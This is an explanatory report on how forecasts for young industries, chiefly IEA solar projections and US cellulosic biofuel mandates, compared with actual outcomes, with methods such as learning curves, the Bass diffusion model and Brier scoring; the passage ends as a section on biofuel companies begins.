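# How forecasts for new industries turned out, and what this means for forecasting AI adoption

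## What a forecast for a young industry is and how to score it

A young industry sells a product for which nobody yet knows how large the market will become, what the product will eventually cost or who will buy it. Solar panels were in that position in the 1970s, self-driving cars were in the 2010s, and artificial intelligence is now. Governments, investors and firms have to plan anyway, so people publish estimates of the year of the first sale, the price in a decade or the number of users. The target dates of many older estimates have now passed. Some industries grew far beyond the estimates, while others are still far short of them. Comparing estimates with outcomes takes some care because numbers that look like predictions often aren't.

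### Forecasts, scenarios, targets and sales pitches

A forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen. Public agencies and research institutes make forecasts so that others can size power grids, budgets and factories. A scenario is a calculation of what would follow if stated assumptions held, and its author need not believe the assumptions. Modelers mostly build scenarios to compare policies. A target is something a government or company wants or has promised, and is meant to direct effort. A sales pitch is the launch date or market size that a founder gives to potential investors. Market-research forecasts, the projections of industry sales that consultancies, banks and research firms publish, fall between forecasts and pitches because founders like to quote the large ones.

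The world's renewable power capacity in 2030 has been the subject of a target, a forecast and a scenario. At the COP28 climate conference in 2023, nearly 200 countries set a target of tripling capacity by 2030, to about 11,000 gigawatts. *Renewable electricity*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, gave a forecast of 9,530 gigawatts, or 2.6 times the 2022 level. The IEA's *Renewables’ global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds* gave a scenario, an "accelerated case" in which countries adopt better policies and capacity reaches 2.8 times the 2022 level. By November 2026 the agency had raised its forecast slightly, to 9,710 gigawatts, according to EconoTimes' *IEA Forecast Puts Global Renewable Capacity Short of 2030 Goal* (2026). If capacity ends up near 9,700 gigawatts, the forecast was good and governments missed the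 target. That result would test the accelerated case only if countries had adopted the better policies.

Most of the confusion about what counts as a forecast comes from scenarios. The IPCC (2023), the United Nations panel on climate science, describes them as "neither predictions nor forecasts". The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026) gives the same warning about every scenario in the agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook*. In the *Outlook*'s exploratory scenarios, the modelers set the starting conditions and see where they lead. The Current Policies Scenario, for instance, assumes that the energy policies firmly in place in August 2026 do not change. In its normative scenarios, the modelers choose an end point, such as net zero emissions by 2050, and map a route to it.

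Readers tend to skip the warning. When the 2025 *Outlook* appeared, many newspapers reported as fact that oil and gas use would keep rising to 2050. Sustainability by Numbers' *Will oil and gas consumption keep rising through 2050?* traced the headlines to the Current Policies Scenario alone. The IEA notes that this scenario tends to show new technologies spreading more slowly than they have in recent years. A scenario is still worth checking against what happened if ministries and investors plan on it as if it were a forecast. Any gap may come from a policy change that the modelers deliberately left out or from a poor assumption about cost, and only the second is a modeling error.

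### What people forecast

A forecast can be about the date of the first sale, the cost of a unit, the capacity to make or install it, the number of users, the industry's revenue or its share of a larger market. A forecaster can be right about one of these and far off on another. If the price of a product falls by 90% while unit sales rise tenfold, revenue stays the same, so a forecaster who predicted unit sales correctly but assumed a constant price would overestimate revenue by a factor of ten.

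An industry can also be early on one measure and late on another. Xerox's research center built a personal computer, the Alto, in the 1970s, but Xerox never realized its commercial potential, which Apple later did with the Macintosh. A forecaster could have been right to predict a working machine within a few years and still been wrong to predict mass sales from Xerox. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) found that the time between development and market launch was long for consumer durables, and that the longer it was, the longer sales then took to peak. A late launch is therefore some evidence of slow uptake afterwards, so a forecaster who only moves the whole sales curve later by the length of the delay is probably still too optimistic.

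### Growth rates, learning curves and S-curves

Market-research forecasts usually come as a yearly growth rate, and small differences in the rate compound into large differences in market size. A $1 billion market that grows at a rate g for n years reaches (1 + g)^n billion dollars. After ten years, that is about $9.3 billion at 25% a year and $4.0 billion at 15%. The market doubles roughly every three years at the higher rate and every five at the lower. The same formula gives the actual growth rate from later sales. If sales after ten years are $2 billion, the industry has grown by about 7% a year. Most businesses would consider that respectable, but a company that built factories for 25% growth would be left with disastrous overcapacity.

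For costs, the standard tool is the learning curve, also called the experience curve or Wright's law after Theodore Wright, who described it for airplanes in 1936:

cost = a·x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production (every unit made so far), a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) defines the "learning rate" as the fractional fall in cost per doubling, 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to b ≈ 0.32. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the cost to 0.8^10, or about 11%, of what it was. Ten doublings multiply cumulative production by 1,024, which is feasible for a product that starts from almost nothing and close to impossible for a mature one.

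Solar panels are the usual example. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* puts their price at $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, while cumulative capacity rose from 0.3 megawatts to about 578,600, nearly 21 doublings. The article gives a learning rate of 20% per doubling, an average over many studies, but its figures for 1976 and 2019 imply about 24%. (A footnote gets 19.3% from the same figures because of an error in the exponent.) The four-point difference compounds over 21 doublings, so at exactly 20% the 2019 price would have been about $1.00 per watt, more than two and a half times the actual price.

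A learning curve relates cost to cumulative production rather than to time. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) points out that this adds a step, because forecasting a price for 2035 first requires forecasting how much the industry will have made by then. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) shows that when cumulative production grows at a steady rate, projecting cost from production gives the same answer as projecting it from time. For example, if cumulative production doubles every two years and cost falls 20% per doubling, cost falls by about 10.6% a year. A more basic problem is that most technologies do not follow a learning curve at all, according to Our World in Data. Bicycles, fridges and coal power plants, for instance, have not become exponentially cheaper with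 production.

Adoption needs a different shape. It tends to start slowly, speed up, and level off at a ceiling, which gives an S-curve when plotted against time. Everett Rogers, whose 1962 book founded the field, explained the shape by differences among people: a few innovators come first, then early adopters, an early and a late majority, and finally laggards. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey the mathematical models that grew out of this idea. The most widely used comes from Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*:

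dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, and dF/dt is how fast that share is rising. (1 − F) is the share who have not yet adopted. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which those people adopt of their own accord. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much existing adopters raise that rate, so its effect grows with F. Multiplying F by m, the ceiling on the number of adopters, gives the number of people who have adopted by time t.

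If p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, with time in years, adoption at launch runs at 1% of the eventual market per year. After five years, 14% of that market has adopted. Adoption grows fastest at ln(q/p)/(p + q), which is year nine, when just under half has adopted. By year fifteen, 92% has. Someone who saw only the first two or three years would think the product was niche.

Bass tested the equation on historical data for eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. For a young industry, p, q and m are hard to know in advance because there are no sales to fit before launch. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) groups the methods forecasters use instead into managers' opinions, figures from similar products, and Bayesian methods, which start from a range of plausible values and narrow it as data arrive.

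Early sales are a weak guide to how many people will eventually adopt a product. Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* that when people adopt almost entirely by imitation, no unbiased method can accurately estimate the eventual number of adopters until at least two-thirds of the way to the peak in new adoptions. The rate of imitation is easy to estimate, so early data can show how fast a product is spreading well before they show how many people will adopt it. Across twelve innovations, *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* found that each 10% rise in observed adoption went with a rise of roughly 5% in the estimated market size, so early estimates had tended to be too low.

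The basic equation also doesn't account for people who give up the product. This omission hardly matters for a television set, but it can be decisive for a subscription. Langrené and colleagues describe a later version that includes a term for these people.

### Scoring a forecast

The first things to score in a forecast of a quantity are the direction and size of its error, and a ratio is the fairest way to state the size. If a forecaster expects $9.3 billion and the market reaches $2 billion, the forecast was too high by a factor of 4.7. If the two numbers were swapped, it would be too low by the same factor. As percentages, the two errors are +365% and −78%, which makes optimists look far worse than pessimists for an equally bad guess. For a forecast of a date, the natural measure is the number of years it was early or late. If the event still hasn't happened, the scorer can give only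 a minimum error.

A forecast's expected error also depends on its horizon, the time between the forecast and the date it refers to. For a simple trend in the logarithm of cost, Lafond and colleagues give an expected squared error proportional to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the horizon in years and m (not the market ceiling here) is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. With m = 5, the typical error at ten years is five times the error at one year. The error grows because new shocks accumulate each year and because any error in the estimated trend has a larger effect over a longer horizon.

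Forecasts that state probabilities can be tested more strictly. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 20% of the events given a 20% chance occur. The usual overall measure is the Brier score, from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a certain city has no driverless taxis by a certain year, a forecaster who gave them a 90% chance scores 0.81, and one who gave them a 30% chance scores 0.09. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

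Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, added up the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. His worked example has ten forecasts with a score of 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. That constant 30% is a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and beating it shows skill. The constant forecaster would have been perfectly calibrated but unable to tell a wet day from a dry one. A longer series of 85 real forecasts showed a more familiar problem, overconfidence. When forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time.

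*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes forecasting tournaments, funded by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015, that later used the same kind of score to determine the winners. The score only partly suits young industries, because founders and market researchers seldom attach probabilities to their numbers and the base rate is debatable. For cultivated meat (meat grown from animal cells in vessels), the right comparison might be other new foods, other biotechnology or venture-backed companies in general.

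### Vague wording and hindsight

A forecast like "self-driving cars will be on the road by 2020" is too vague to score. It came true early if test cars with a safety driver count, but it failed if it means cars that anyone can buy and sleep in. Others can score a forecast only if it names the product, the place, the date and the rule for counting. The counting rule matters more than it seems to, because the share of firms that have ever tried a product can be several times the share that used it in the past two weeks. Words such as "could" and "up to" also make a forecast hard to score, because no outcome contradicts them.

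Hindsight also distorts a track record, because later events affect which forecasts people repeat. Probably the best-known bad forecast in computing is the 1943 remark attributed to IBM's president, Thomas Watson, that the world market might be five computers. Our World in Data repeats it, but a footnote says the first known reference is a *Der Spiegel* article from 1965, so Watson may never have said it. People still repeat the line because computers succeeded. A collection of such quotations would suggest that experts always underestimate technology, while a collection of forecasts about flying cars and moon colonies would suggest the opposite.

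More careful collections have a milder form of the problem. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) warn in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* that reviewing only a few studies risks serious bias, because those studies may not represent the rest. They set search rules in advance, screened 5,498 articles and kept 25. Nagy and colleagues included all 62 technologies for which they could find at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data. That rule is fair, but it excludes products that died within a few years.

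Solar power, biofuels, self-driving cars, cultivated meat and meal kits are also not a random sample of young industries. They are well known largely because the forecast errors or the investments were large. Their histories can show how particular forecasts went wrong and by how much, but not what share of all such forecasts go wrong. Estimating that share would require a collection of forecasts whose compilers set the rules for inclusion before looking at the outcomes.

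## Solar power: forecasts that were too low

In about twenty years, solar panels went from a niche product to the power source with the most installed capacity in the world. The world first installed a gigawatt of panels in a single year in 2004. A gigawatt is a billion watts, and panels deliver their full capacity only in full sun. Yearly additions reached 10 gigawatts in 2010 and 100 in 2019, according to the *Energy Transition Outlook* (2022) from DNV, a Norwegian company that advises the energy industry. pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) gives the 2025 figure as 605 gigawatts. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts total capacity at the end of that year at about 2,800 gigawatts.

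Most published projections were far below solar power's actual growth. The IEA's are the best known, because the agency publishes new ones every year in its *World Energy Outlook* and governments and investors use them for planning.

### The Outlook's projections and what the world built

Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, has for years kept up a chart of the *Outlook*'s solar projections. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* explains the pattern. In the New Policies Scenario, for many years the *Outlook*'s main one, yearly installations stay at roughly their current level throughout the projection. In each new edition, the modelers raise the starting point to match the latest data, and the line goes flat again. The chart therefore shows actual installations as one steep curve, with a row of nearly horizontal lines extending to the right from it.

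The 2010 edition is a good one to check because its dates have passed. Its New Policies Scenario projected that the world would have 180 gigawatts of solar power in 2024. The world had 178 gigawatts by the end of 2014, according to industry data in *Charge Carrier Dynamics of Methylammonium Lead-Iodide Perovskite Solar Cells* (2016), and about 2,200 by the end of 2024. The projected date was therefore ten years too late, and the projected capacity for 2024 was too low by a factor of 12. The projection also closely fits Koomey's description. Total capacity was about 40 gigawatts at the end of 2010, so reaching 180 in fourteen years would require adding 10 gigawatts a year, the same amount the world installed in 2010.

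Later editions started from much higher levels, but yearly additions still reached the forecast levels early. PV Tech's *IEA: Solar PV to contribute more than half of new power capacity to 2030* reports the 2023 edition's forecast for additions in 2030. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports the 2025 edition's forecast for average yearly additions over the decade to 2035.

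| Edition and scenario | Projected (gigawatts) | Actual (gigawatts) | Actual ÷ projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, New Policies | 180 in total in 2024 | about 2,200 in total in 2024 | 12 |
| 2022, Net Zero by 2050 | at most 657 a year, in 2040 | 605 added in 2025 | 0.9, fifteen years early |
| 2023, Stated Policies | 500 added in 2030 | 605 added in 2025 | 1.2, five years early |
| 2025, Current Policies | about 540 a year to 2035 | 605 added in 2025 | 1.1 |

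Only the first row's forecast has reached its target year. The other three rows compare a forecast for a future year with the most recent full year, and additions could still fall before then. The second row is also a normative scenario, with its end point fixed in advance. Even so, actual additions came within 10% of that scenario's highest yearly figure fifteen years early.

A large percentage increase can come from nearly constant yearly growth. Solar power grows by 344% by 2035 under the stated policies in the 2025 *Outlook*, according to *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* (Evans and Nam, 2025). The world generated about 2,200 terawatt-hours from solar in 2024, so this means adding an average of about 690 terawatt-hours each year for eleven years. The actual rise in 2025 was 600. Steady installations at only slightly more than the present rate would therefore be enough to meet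 the projection.

Estimates of how much solar was installed vary by source. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) puts new solar capacity in 2025 at about 510 gigawatts (TaiyangNews, *IRENA: Global Solar PV Additions Exceeded 510 GW In 2025*), while the trade association SolarPower Europe puts it at 664 (PVTIME, *Global PV Additions Set for First Two-Decade Fall in 2026*). Part of the gap arises because some counts measure the direct current that panels produce and others measure the smaller amount of alternating current that reaches the grid. The higher figure is 30% above the lower one, so a forecast that misses by 10% or 20% may match another organization's count, but a miss by a factor of 12 is far too large to explain this way.

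### A review of thirty years of Outlooks

Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland reviewed the business-as-usual and normative scenarios in every edition of the *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022. In their summary for pv magazine, they write that its projections of primary energy demand (energy in its raw form, such as coal or crude oil) and final energy demand (what users consume) were largely accurate. The projections for renewable power were too low across the editions, most of all for solar.

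The same modelers could forecast total energy use well and solar badly because the two grow at such different rates. Total energy use is large and changes by a few percent a year, so even a careless projection can't go far off in a decade. Solar started from almost nothing and grew by tens of percent a year, and an error in a growth rate that high compounds quickly. The error barely affected the total, because even in 2025 solar supplied only a little over 8% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of energy use. An agency could therefore have an excellent record on the number most of its readers cared about and learn little from it about solar.

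The review also compares the *Outlook* with the LUT researchers' own model, and this comparison needs more caution. The highest solar capacity in any edition they studied is 15.5 terawatts (15,500 gigawatts) in 2050, in the 2022 net-zero scenario. Their earlier work has 63.4 terawatts. They attribute the gap partly to batteries, since the IEA's scenario has 3.9 terawatts of storage in 2050 and theirs has 13.5. They also argue that the IEA assumes too little solar electricity will go to making hydrogen and synthetic fuels, a process that could use power when the sun is shining.

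Those arguments are about how much solar could eventually grow. They don't explain the forecasting errors so far, which happened while solar supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity and most grids could absorb it without much storage. The comparison is also between two projections for 2050, so nobody can check either of them yet.

### Why the lines stayed flat

A scenario of this type starts from a list of policies. Carbon Brief's *‘Profound shifts’ underway in energy system, says IEA World Energy Outlook*, on the 2019 edition, explains that the main scenario "aims to mirror the outcome of policies already set out by governments". If a country has promised a subsidy until 2022, the modelers can include it until then, but they can't assume an extension that parliament hasn't passed. Governments kept extending and adding support for solar, so each edition left out policies that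 the next one had to include. This biases solar forecasts downward for as long as governments keep increasing their support.

Next, modelers assume a cost for solar panels in each future year. If the assumed cost is high, solar is worth building only where a policy pays for it, so additions stop growing when the listed policies run out. Panel prices fell by 80% in the decade or so to 2022, according to pv magazine India (2022). A modeler who expected half that fall would have forecast that solar would be uncompetitive in many places where it later became the cheapest option.

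Forecasts also included limits on growth. Lafond and colleagues note that academic and professional projections, including the IEA's from 2014, generally had solar slowing down for reasons such as intermittency (the panels produce nothing at night) and the lack of storage. The 2023 *Outlook* clearly includes a limit unrelated to manufacturing. In its Stated Policies Scenario, the world installs only 500 gigawatts of panels in 2030, although factories would be able to make more than 1,200 gigawatts a year by the end of the decade.

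The last step makes a forecast of flat installations look reasonable to the modelers. On a learning curve, costs fall only as fast as cumulative production doubles. If the world has C gigawatts and adds a constant a gigawatts every year, the first doubling takes C/a years, the second 2C/a and the third 4C/a. Starting from 2,800 gigawatts and adding 605 a year, the doublings take 4.6, 9.3 and 18.5 years. So if installations are flat, even a model with a sound learning curve will show costs falling more and more slowly, which gives nobody a reason to install more. Between 2014 and 2025, total capacity doubled four times, or about once every 2.8 years. Cheaper panels led to more sales, which made panels cheaper. A model can't reproduce this loop if the modelers fix the path of costs in advance or cap yearly additions.

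Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each of these steps contributed to the low forecasts. The IEA chose the policy rule deliberately and is open about it. The cost path and the growth limits are judgments, and repeating them after a decade of contrary data is harder to defend.

### The defense that scenarios are not forecasts

The IEA usually answers that the *Outlook* contains no forecasts, and the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Five Lessons From the IEA's 2025 World Energy Outlook* repeats the point. This excuses errors caused by changes in the law, but not errors in judging how many panels people would buy at a given price under the laws the modelers had assumed.

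Journalists had already reported scenarios as forecasts before the 2025 headlines about oil and gas. When the 2022 edition came out, pv magazine India wrote that "the IEA expects" yearly additions to reach 650 gigawatts in 2030. The number appears to come from the net-zero scenario, in which additions peak at 657 gigawatts.

A more direct test of the IEA's judgment is its shorter-range reports on renewable energy, which it does call forecasts. The IEA's *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV*, which announced *Renewables 2025*, calls that report the agency's "latest medium-term forecast". If the *Outlook* was low only because of its policy rule, these reports should have no bias.

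PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* (2021) reports that in spring 2021 the IEA forecast 145 gigawatts of new solar for 2021 and 162 for 2022. The world added about 150 gigawatts in 2021, so the first forecast was only 3% too low, but a third of the year had already passed when the IEA made it. In 2022 the world added more than 200 gigawatts, at least 1.2 times the forecast. The IEA had just raised its renewables forecasts by about 25% from the previous November. If the increase applied evenly to solar, the November forecast for 2021 was about 116 gigawatts, and the world added 1.3 times that.

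These forecasts were also too low, so the policy rule can't be the whole explanation. Their errors were much smaller than the *Outlook*'s, but they looked only a year or two ahead, and errors grow with the horizon. A forecaster who is 20% too low after one year and keeps making the same mistake in the growth rate will be too low by a factor of about 9 after ten years. The *Outlook*'s larger errors may well come from the same mistake, compounded over more years.

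By 2025 the bias in short-range forecasts had mostly gone. The IEA's *Renewables 2025* forecast that solar additions for the year would approach 600 gigawatts, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, and the actual total was 605. However, the IEA published its forecast in October, when most of the year was over.

### Commercial forecasters were low too

Firms that sell forecasts to solar companies also produced forecasts that were too low. These firms have no motive to favor fossil fuels, a bias that some critics infer from the low forecasts of the IEA, which answers to governments.

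In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie projected that yearly solar installations would top out at 120 to 125 gigawatts through 2024. The world passed that level in 2020, installing about 135 gigawatts despite the pandemic, according to PV Tech. In 2024 it installed about 540 gigawatts by the IEA's count, more than four times the projected peak. Wood Mackenzie's forecast was as flat as any in the *Outlook*, even though the firm was free to include whatever policies it thought likely.

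BloombergNEF, a research firm owned by Bloomberg, did better. In 2019 it forecast that 124 to 157 gigawatts would be installed in 2021, and by early 2021 it had raised that range to 160 to 209. If the outcome was 150 gigawatts, the 2019 range was right and the 2021 range was too high. But BloombergNEF counts more installations than the IEA does, and by its count the 2019 range looks too low. According to PV Tech, BloombergNEF said its forecasts had almost always been close to actual installations or significantly below them.

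DNV's 2022 outlook forecast that the world would add 300 to 500 gigawatts of solar a year from 2030 onwards. Annual additions passed 500 gigawatts in 2024. In 2025 the analytics company GlobalData forecast 4.8 terawatts of solar worldwide by the end of 2030. The IEA's official forecast that October was higher, implying about 5.8 terawatts, though some of the difference may come from how the two count capacity.

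Because so many separate organizations erred in the same direction, a shared habit is a more likely cause than a fault in one agency's model. Forecasters seem to assume that growth that depends on policies, auctions and signed contracts will stop when the ones they can already see run out. PV Tech reports that a single decision, the US government's two-year extension of its solar tax credits at the end of 2020, led Wood Mackenzie to raise its US forecast for 2021–2024 by 17%.

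Extending the past trend would have produced a forecast that was too high. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) reports that solar energy grew by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013. At that rate it would supply 20% of the world's primary energy in 2027, a result the paper presents only as an extrapolation. Growth at 42.5% a year would have multiplied output by 49 between 2014 and 2025. Output grew only 14-fold, from roughly 196 terawatt-hours (assuming each panel ran for the equivalent of 1,100 hours at full power) to 2,800. The extrapolation was therefore too high by a factor of about 3.4 by 2025. That miss is much smaller than the 2010 *Outlook*'s, over a somewhat shorter period, but still large enough to bankrupt a company that had built panel factories based on it.

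### The fall in 2026

On November 4, 2026, the Australian news site Renew Economy published a *Chart of the Day* article about a new book on how the IEA has consistently underestimated solar (Hannam, 2026). Within days, the IEA published *Renewables 2026*, which forecast that the world's yearly additions of renewable power would fall.

The main cause is China, which installed nearly 370 of the 605 gigawatts in 2025. Developers there could get a long-term fixed price for their power until the end of May 2025, and have had to compete in auctions since then. They rushed to finish projects before the change, and installations slowed in the second half of the year. *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that China's solar additions in the first nine months of 2026 were almost 55% lower than a year earlier. Some of that drop is due to the rush in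 the same months of 2025. But the auctions have also made solar farms less profitable, and that will still be true once the year-earlier figures no longer include the rush.

The IEA expects world additions of all renewables to fall by 11% in 2026, to 733 gigawatts, which would still be the second-highest year ever. (This implies about 824 gigawatts in 2025, so the agency has presumably revised the 800 it gave in April.) Other organizations also expect a fall. GlobalData attributes the fall in solar to policy changes in the United States and Pakistan as well as China, and expects growth to return from 2027, according to Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026). IRENA's head, Francesco La Camera, pointed to trade barriers and inadequate transmission grids, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Mundo gerará menos energia renovável pela primeira vez em cinco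 anos* (2026).

Sources disagree on how long the run of record years had lasted. The IEA's *Global Energy Review* counts 2025 as the 23rd record year in a row for renewables, but the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, from the 2025 *Outlook*, already counts 2024 as the 23rd. Kizhakedath's account of *Renewables 2026* puts the run at 21 years. La Camera spoke of the first fall in five years. For solar alone, GlobalData reports the first fall since 2018, and SolarPower Europe the first in two decades. The safest conclusion is that, by most counts, additions had grown almost without a break since the early 2000s.

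Solar output can also keep rising when annual additions fall, because existing panels keep generating power. Many of the panels installed in 2025 will have their first full year of operation in 2026. In July the IEA expected solar output to rise by around 600 terawatt-hours in 2026, about the same as the record rise of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Global electricity demand to accelerate as renewables become largest electricity source* (2026).

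Many people in the field had come to assume that the official solar forecast is always too low. In October 2025 the IEA forecast that yearly installations would slow slightly between 2026 and 2028. Someone who applied the rule would have raised that forecast and predicted another record. If other renewables add about 200 gigawatts in 2026, as they did in 2025, the IEA's new total for all renewables leaves about 530 for solar. In that case the 2025 forecast was right about the slowdown and, if anything, too high. Solar installations would also be close to the 540 gigawatts a year in the Current Policies Scenario, the flattest of the recent projections.

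The rule gave the direction of the correction but not its size, which ranged from a factor of 12 for forecasts fourteen years ahead to almost nothing for a year that was nearly over. It also relied on a long period in which governments mostly added support. China's change to auctions was a policy decision too, and it came when China accounted for 61% of sales. Nobody could have learned the effect of such a decision from past forecast errors, because almost all of those errors came from years of growth.

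One bad year doesn't make the old projections accurate, and we can learn little from it about where solar will level off. The IEA has cut its forecast for China's renewable additions by 13%, and it expects them to be 13% lower in 2031 than in 2025 even after a recovery. It forecasts 3.6 terawatts of new solar worldwide from 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That averages 600 gigawatts a year, almost exactly what the world installed in 2025, so the IEA is again forecasting a flat market. The LUT researchers expect the market to reach 1,000 gigawatts a year in or before 2030. That would take growth of roughly 17% a year from about 530 gigawatts in 2026, which is slower than solar has usually grown but much faster than the IEA now expects.

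## Biofuels: production targets that were missed

While official solar projections were far too low, the US government's targets for another young industry, cellulosic biofuel, were far too high. Cellulosic biofuel is made from the inedible parts of plants, such as corn stalks, wood and grasses. In December 2007 Congress passed a law calling for 16 billion gallons in 2022, slightly more than all the ethanol the country ended up making from corn that year. In 2022 producers earned credits for only about 670 million gallons, and more than 95% of that was biogas, mostly from landfills. As a prediction of liquid fuel, the target was too high by a factor of over 400.

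### Why stalks are harder to use than kernels

US producers have made ethanol from corn since the 1970s. A corn kernel is mostly starch, a chain of glucose that cheap enzymes can split, and yeast turns the glucose into alcohol. Sugarcane is even easier to convert because its juice already contains sugar.

Stalks and wood also contain long chains of glucose, but in cellulose the chains are packed into tight crystals. These crystals are surrounded by hemicellulose (a chain of mixed sugars) and lignin (which makes wood stiff). A producer has to open up this structure with heat, steam or acid, add a larger dose of enzymes, and then ferment a mixture of sugars, some of which ordinary yeast can't use. The lignin doesn't ferment at all. Some companies used heat instead of fermentation. Gasification heats the plant matter until it becomes a gas, which a catalyst turns into alcohol. Pyrolysis heats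 it without oxygen to produce an oil that a refinery can upgrade.

Collecting the material is also difficult. At a typical yield of about 80 gallons per dry ton, a plant that makes 25 million gallons a year needs more than 300,000 tons of stalks, or about 600,000 half-ton bales. Farmers harvest the stalks within a few weeks, so someone has to store a year's supply and keep it dry. Bales also contain soil and stones, which wear out machinery. Idle time is expensive because cellulosic plants cost several times as much to build as corn plants of the same capacity, and running one at half capacity doubles the construction cost per gallon.

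Producing 16 billion gallons would have taken 640 plants of that size. Companies would have had to open about 43 a year for fifteen years, starting from none.

### The schedule in the law and actual production

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the program, known as the Renewable Fuel Standard. Each year the EPA must estimate how much cellulosic fuel will be available the following year. If the estimate is below the amount scheduled in the law, the EPA must lower the requirement to the estimate. It has had to do so every year since the schedule began in 2010.

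The program measures fuel in credits, each representing the energy in one gallon of ethanol. The table gives the law's schedule, the EPA's final yearly requirements and the credits producers earned, all in millions of gallons.

| Year | Schedule in the law | EPA requirement | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 10.45 | 0.02 |
| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 | 33 |
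| 2017 | 5,500 | 311 | about 250 |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | about 670 |

Production matched the requirement exactly in 2014 because the EPA set that year's requirement in November 2015, after the year had ended. The jump in production between 2012 and 2014 is misleading because in July 2014 the EPA decided to count natural gas from landfills and similar sources as cellulosic fuel if vehicles run on it. (Much of what rots in a landfill is paper, wood and garden waste.) Of the 33 million gallons in 2014, less than 1 million was liquid. Liquid production was still only about 10 million gallons in 2017. Most of the growth in the table came from the change in the counting rule and then from the expansion of a gas business that already worked.

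Corn ethanol did much better. The law left room for 15 billion gallons a year from 2015, and US production rose from 6.5 billion gallons in 2007 to more than 15 billion in 2016. Producers exported some of it because most American gasoline contains only 10% ethanol, so drivers didn't use it all. Production has stayed near 15 billion gallons a year. Biofuels International's *US corn use for ethanol edges higher in September, USDA reports* gives a figure of 438 million bushels of corn for September 2026. At 2.8 or 2.9 gallons of ethanol per bushel, that is an annual rate of about 15 billion gallons.

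The corn target was much easier to meet. More than a hundred corn ethanol plants were already running in 2007, and the industry needed to grow only 2.3-fold in eight years, using an established process.

### Whether the mandate was a forecast

Congress set the 16 billion gallons as a target to reduce oil imports and support farmers, and it expected the guaranteed demand to persuade investors to build plants. President George W. Bush had already set a goal in January 2006 of making cellulosic ethanol competitive within six years. The waiver rule is evidence that lawmakers knew production might fall short.

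The government's own energy forecasters didn't expect the target of 16 billion gallons to be met. Within months of the law, the Energy Information Administration (EIA) said in its *Annual Energy Outlook* for 2008 that there would probably be too little cellulosic fuel before 2022 and that the EPA would have to issue waivers. The EIA correctly predicted a shortfall but underestimated its size, since later editions still projected that the industry would catch up some years late.

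The EPA's yearly requirement, by contrast, is a forecast, and in its first years it was very inaccurate. For 2012 it was too high by a factor of about 500. The EIA's estimate for the same year, about 7 million gallons, was nearly as far off. An oil industry group sued, and in January 2013 a federal appeals court struck down the 2012 requirement. The EPA had deliberately favored a high number to encourage the industry. The judges ruled that it had to aim for accuracy, because refiners had to pay when the fuel didn't exist.

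The EPA's forecasts were too high partly because it made them by asking companies what they planned to produce, discounting their answers and adding them up. When it first proposed a requirement for 2010, it expected about 70 of the 100 million gallons to come from one company in Alabama, Cello Energy. Weeks later a jury found that Cello had misled its investors. Even if the EPA had cut every company's plans in half, its forecast would still have been too high in a year when actual production was zero.

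The errors became much smaller once biogas dominated the total. The requirement for 2017 was about 20% higher than actual production. For 2018 the EPA stopped adding up biogas companies' plans and instead applied the industry's recent growth rate to its latest production. The resulting requirement was 288 million gallons, and producers made a little over 300 million. The new method needed a few years of real sales, which liquid cellulosic fuel never had.

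### Three companies and what they promised

*What Can Biofuel Commercialization Teach us about Scale, Failure, and Success* (Mohorčich, 2019), written for the think tank Sentience Institute, examines four biofuel firms for lessons that could help makers of cultivated meat. Its most detailed case is KiOR, which planned to turn wood chips into gasoline and diesel by pyrolysis with a catalyst.

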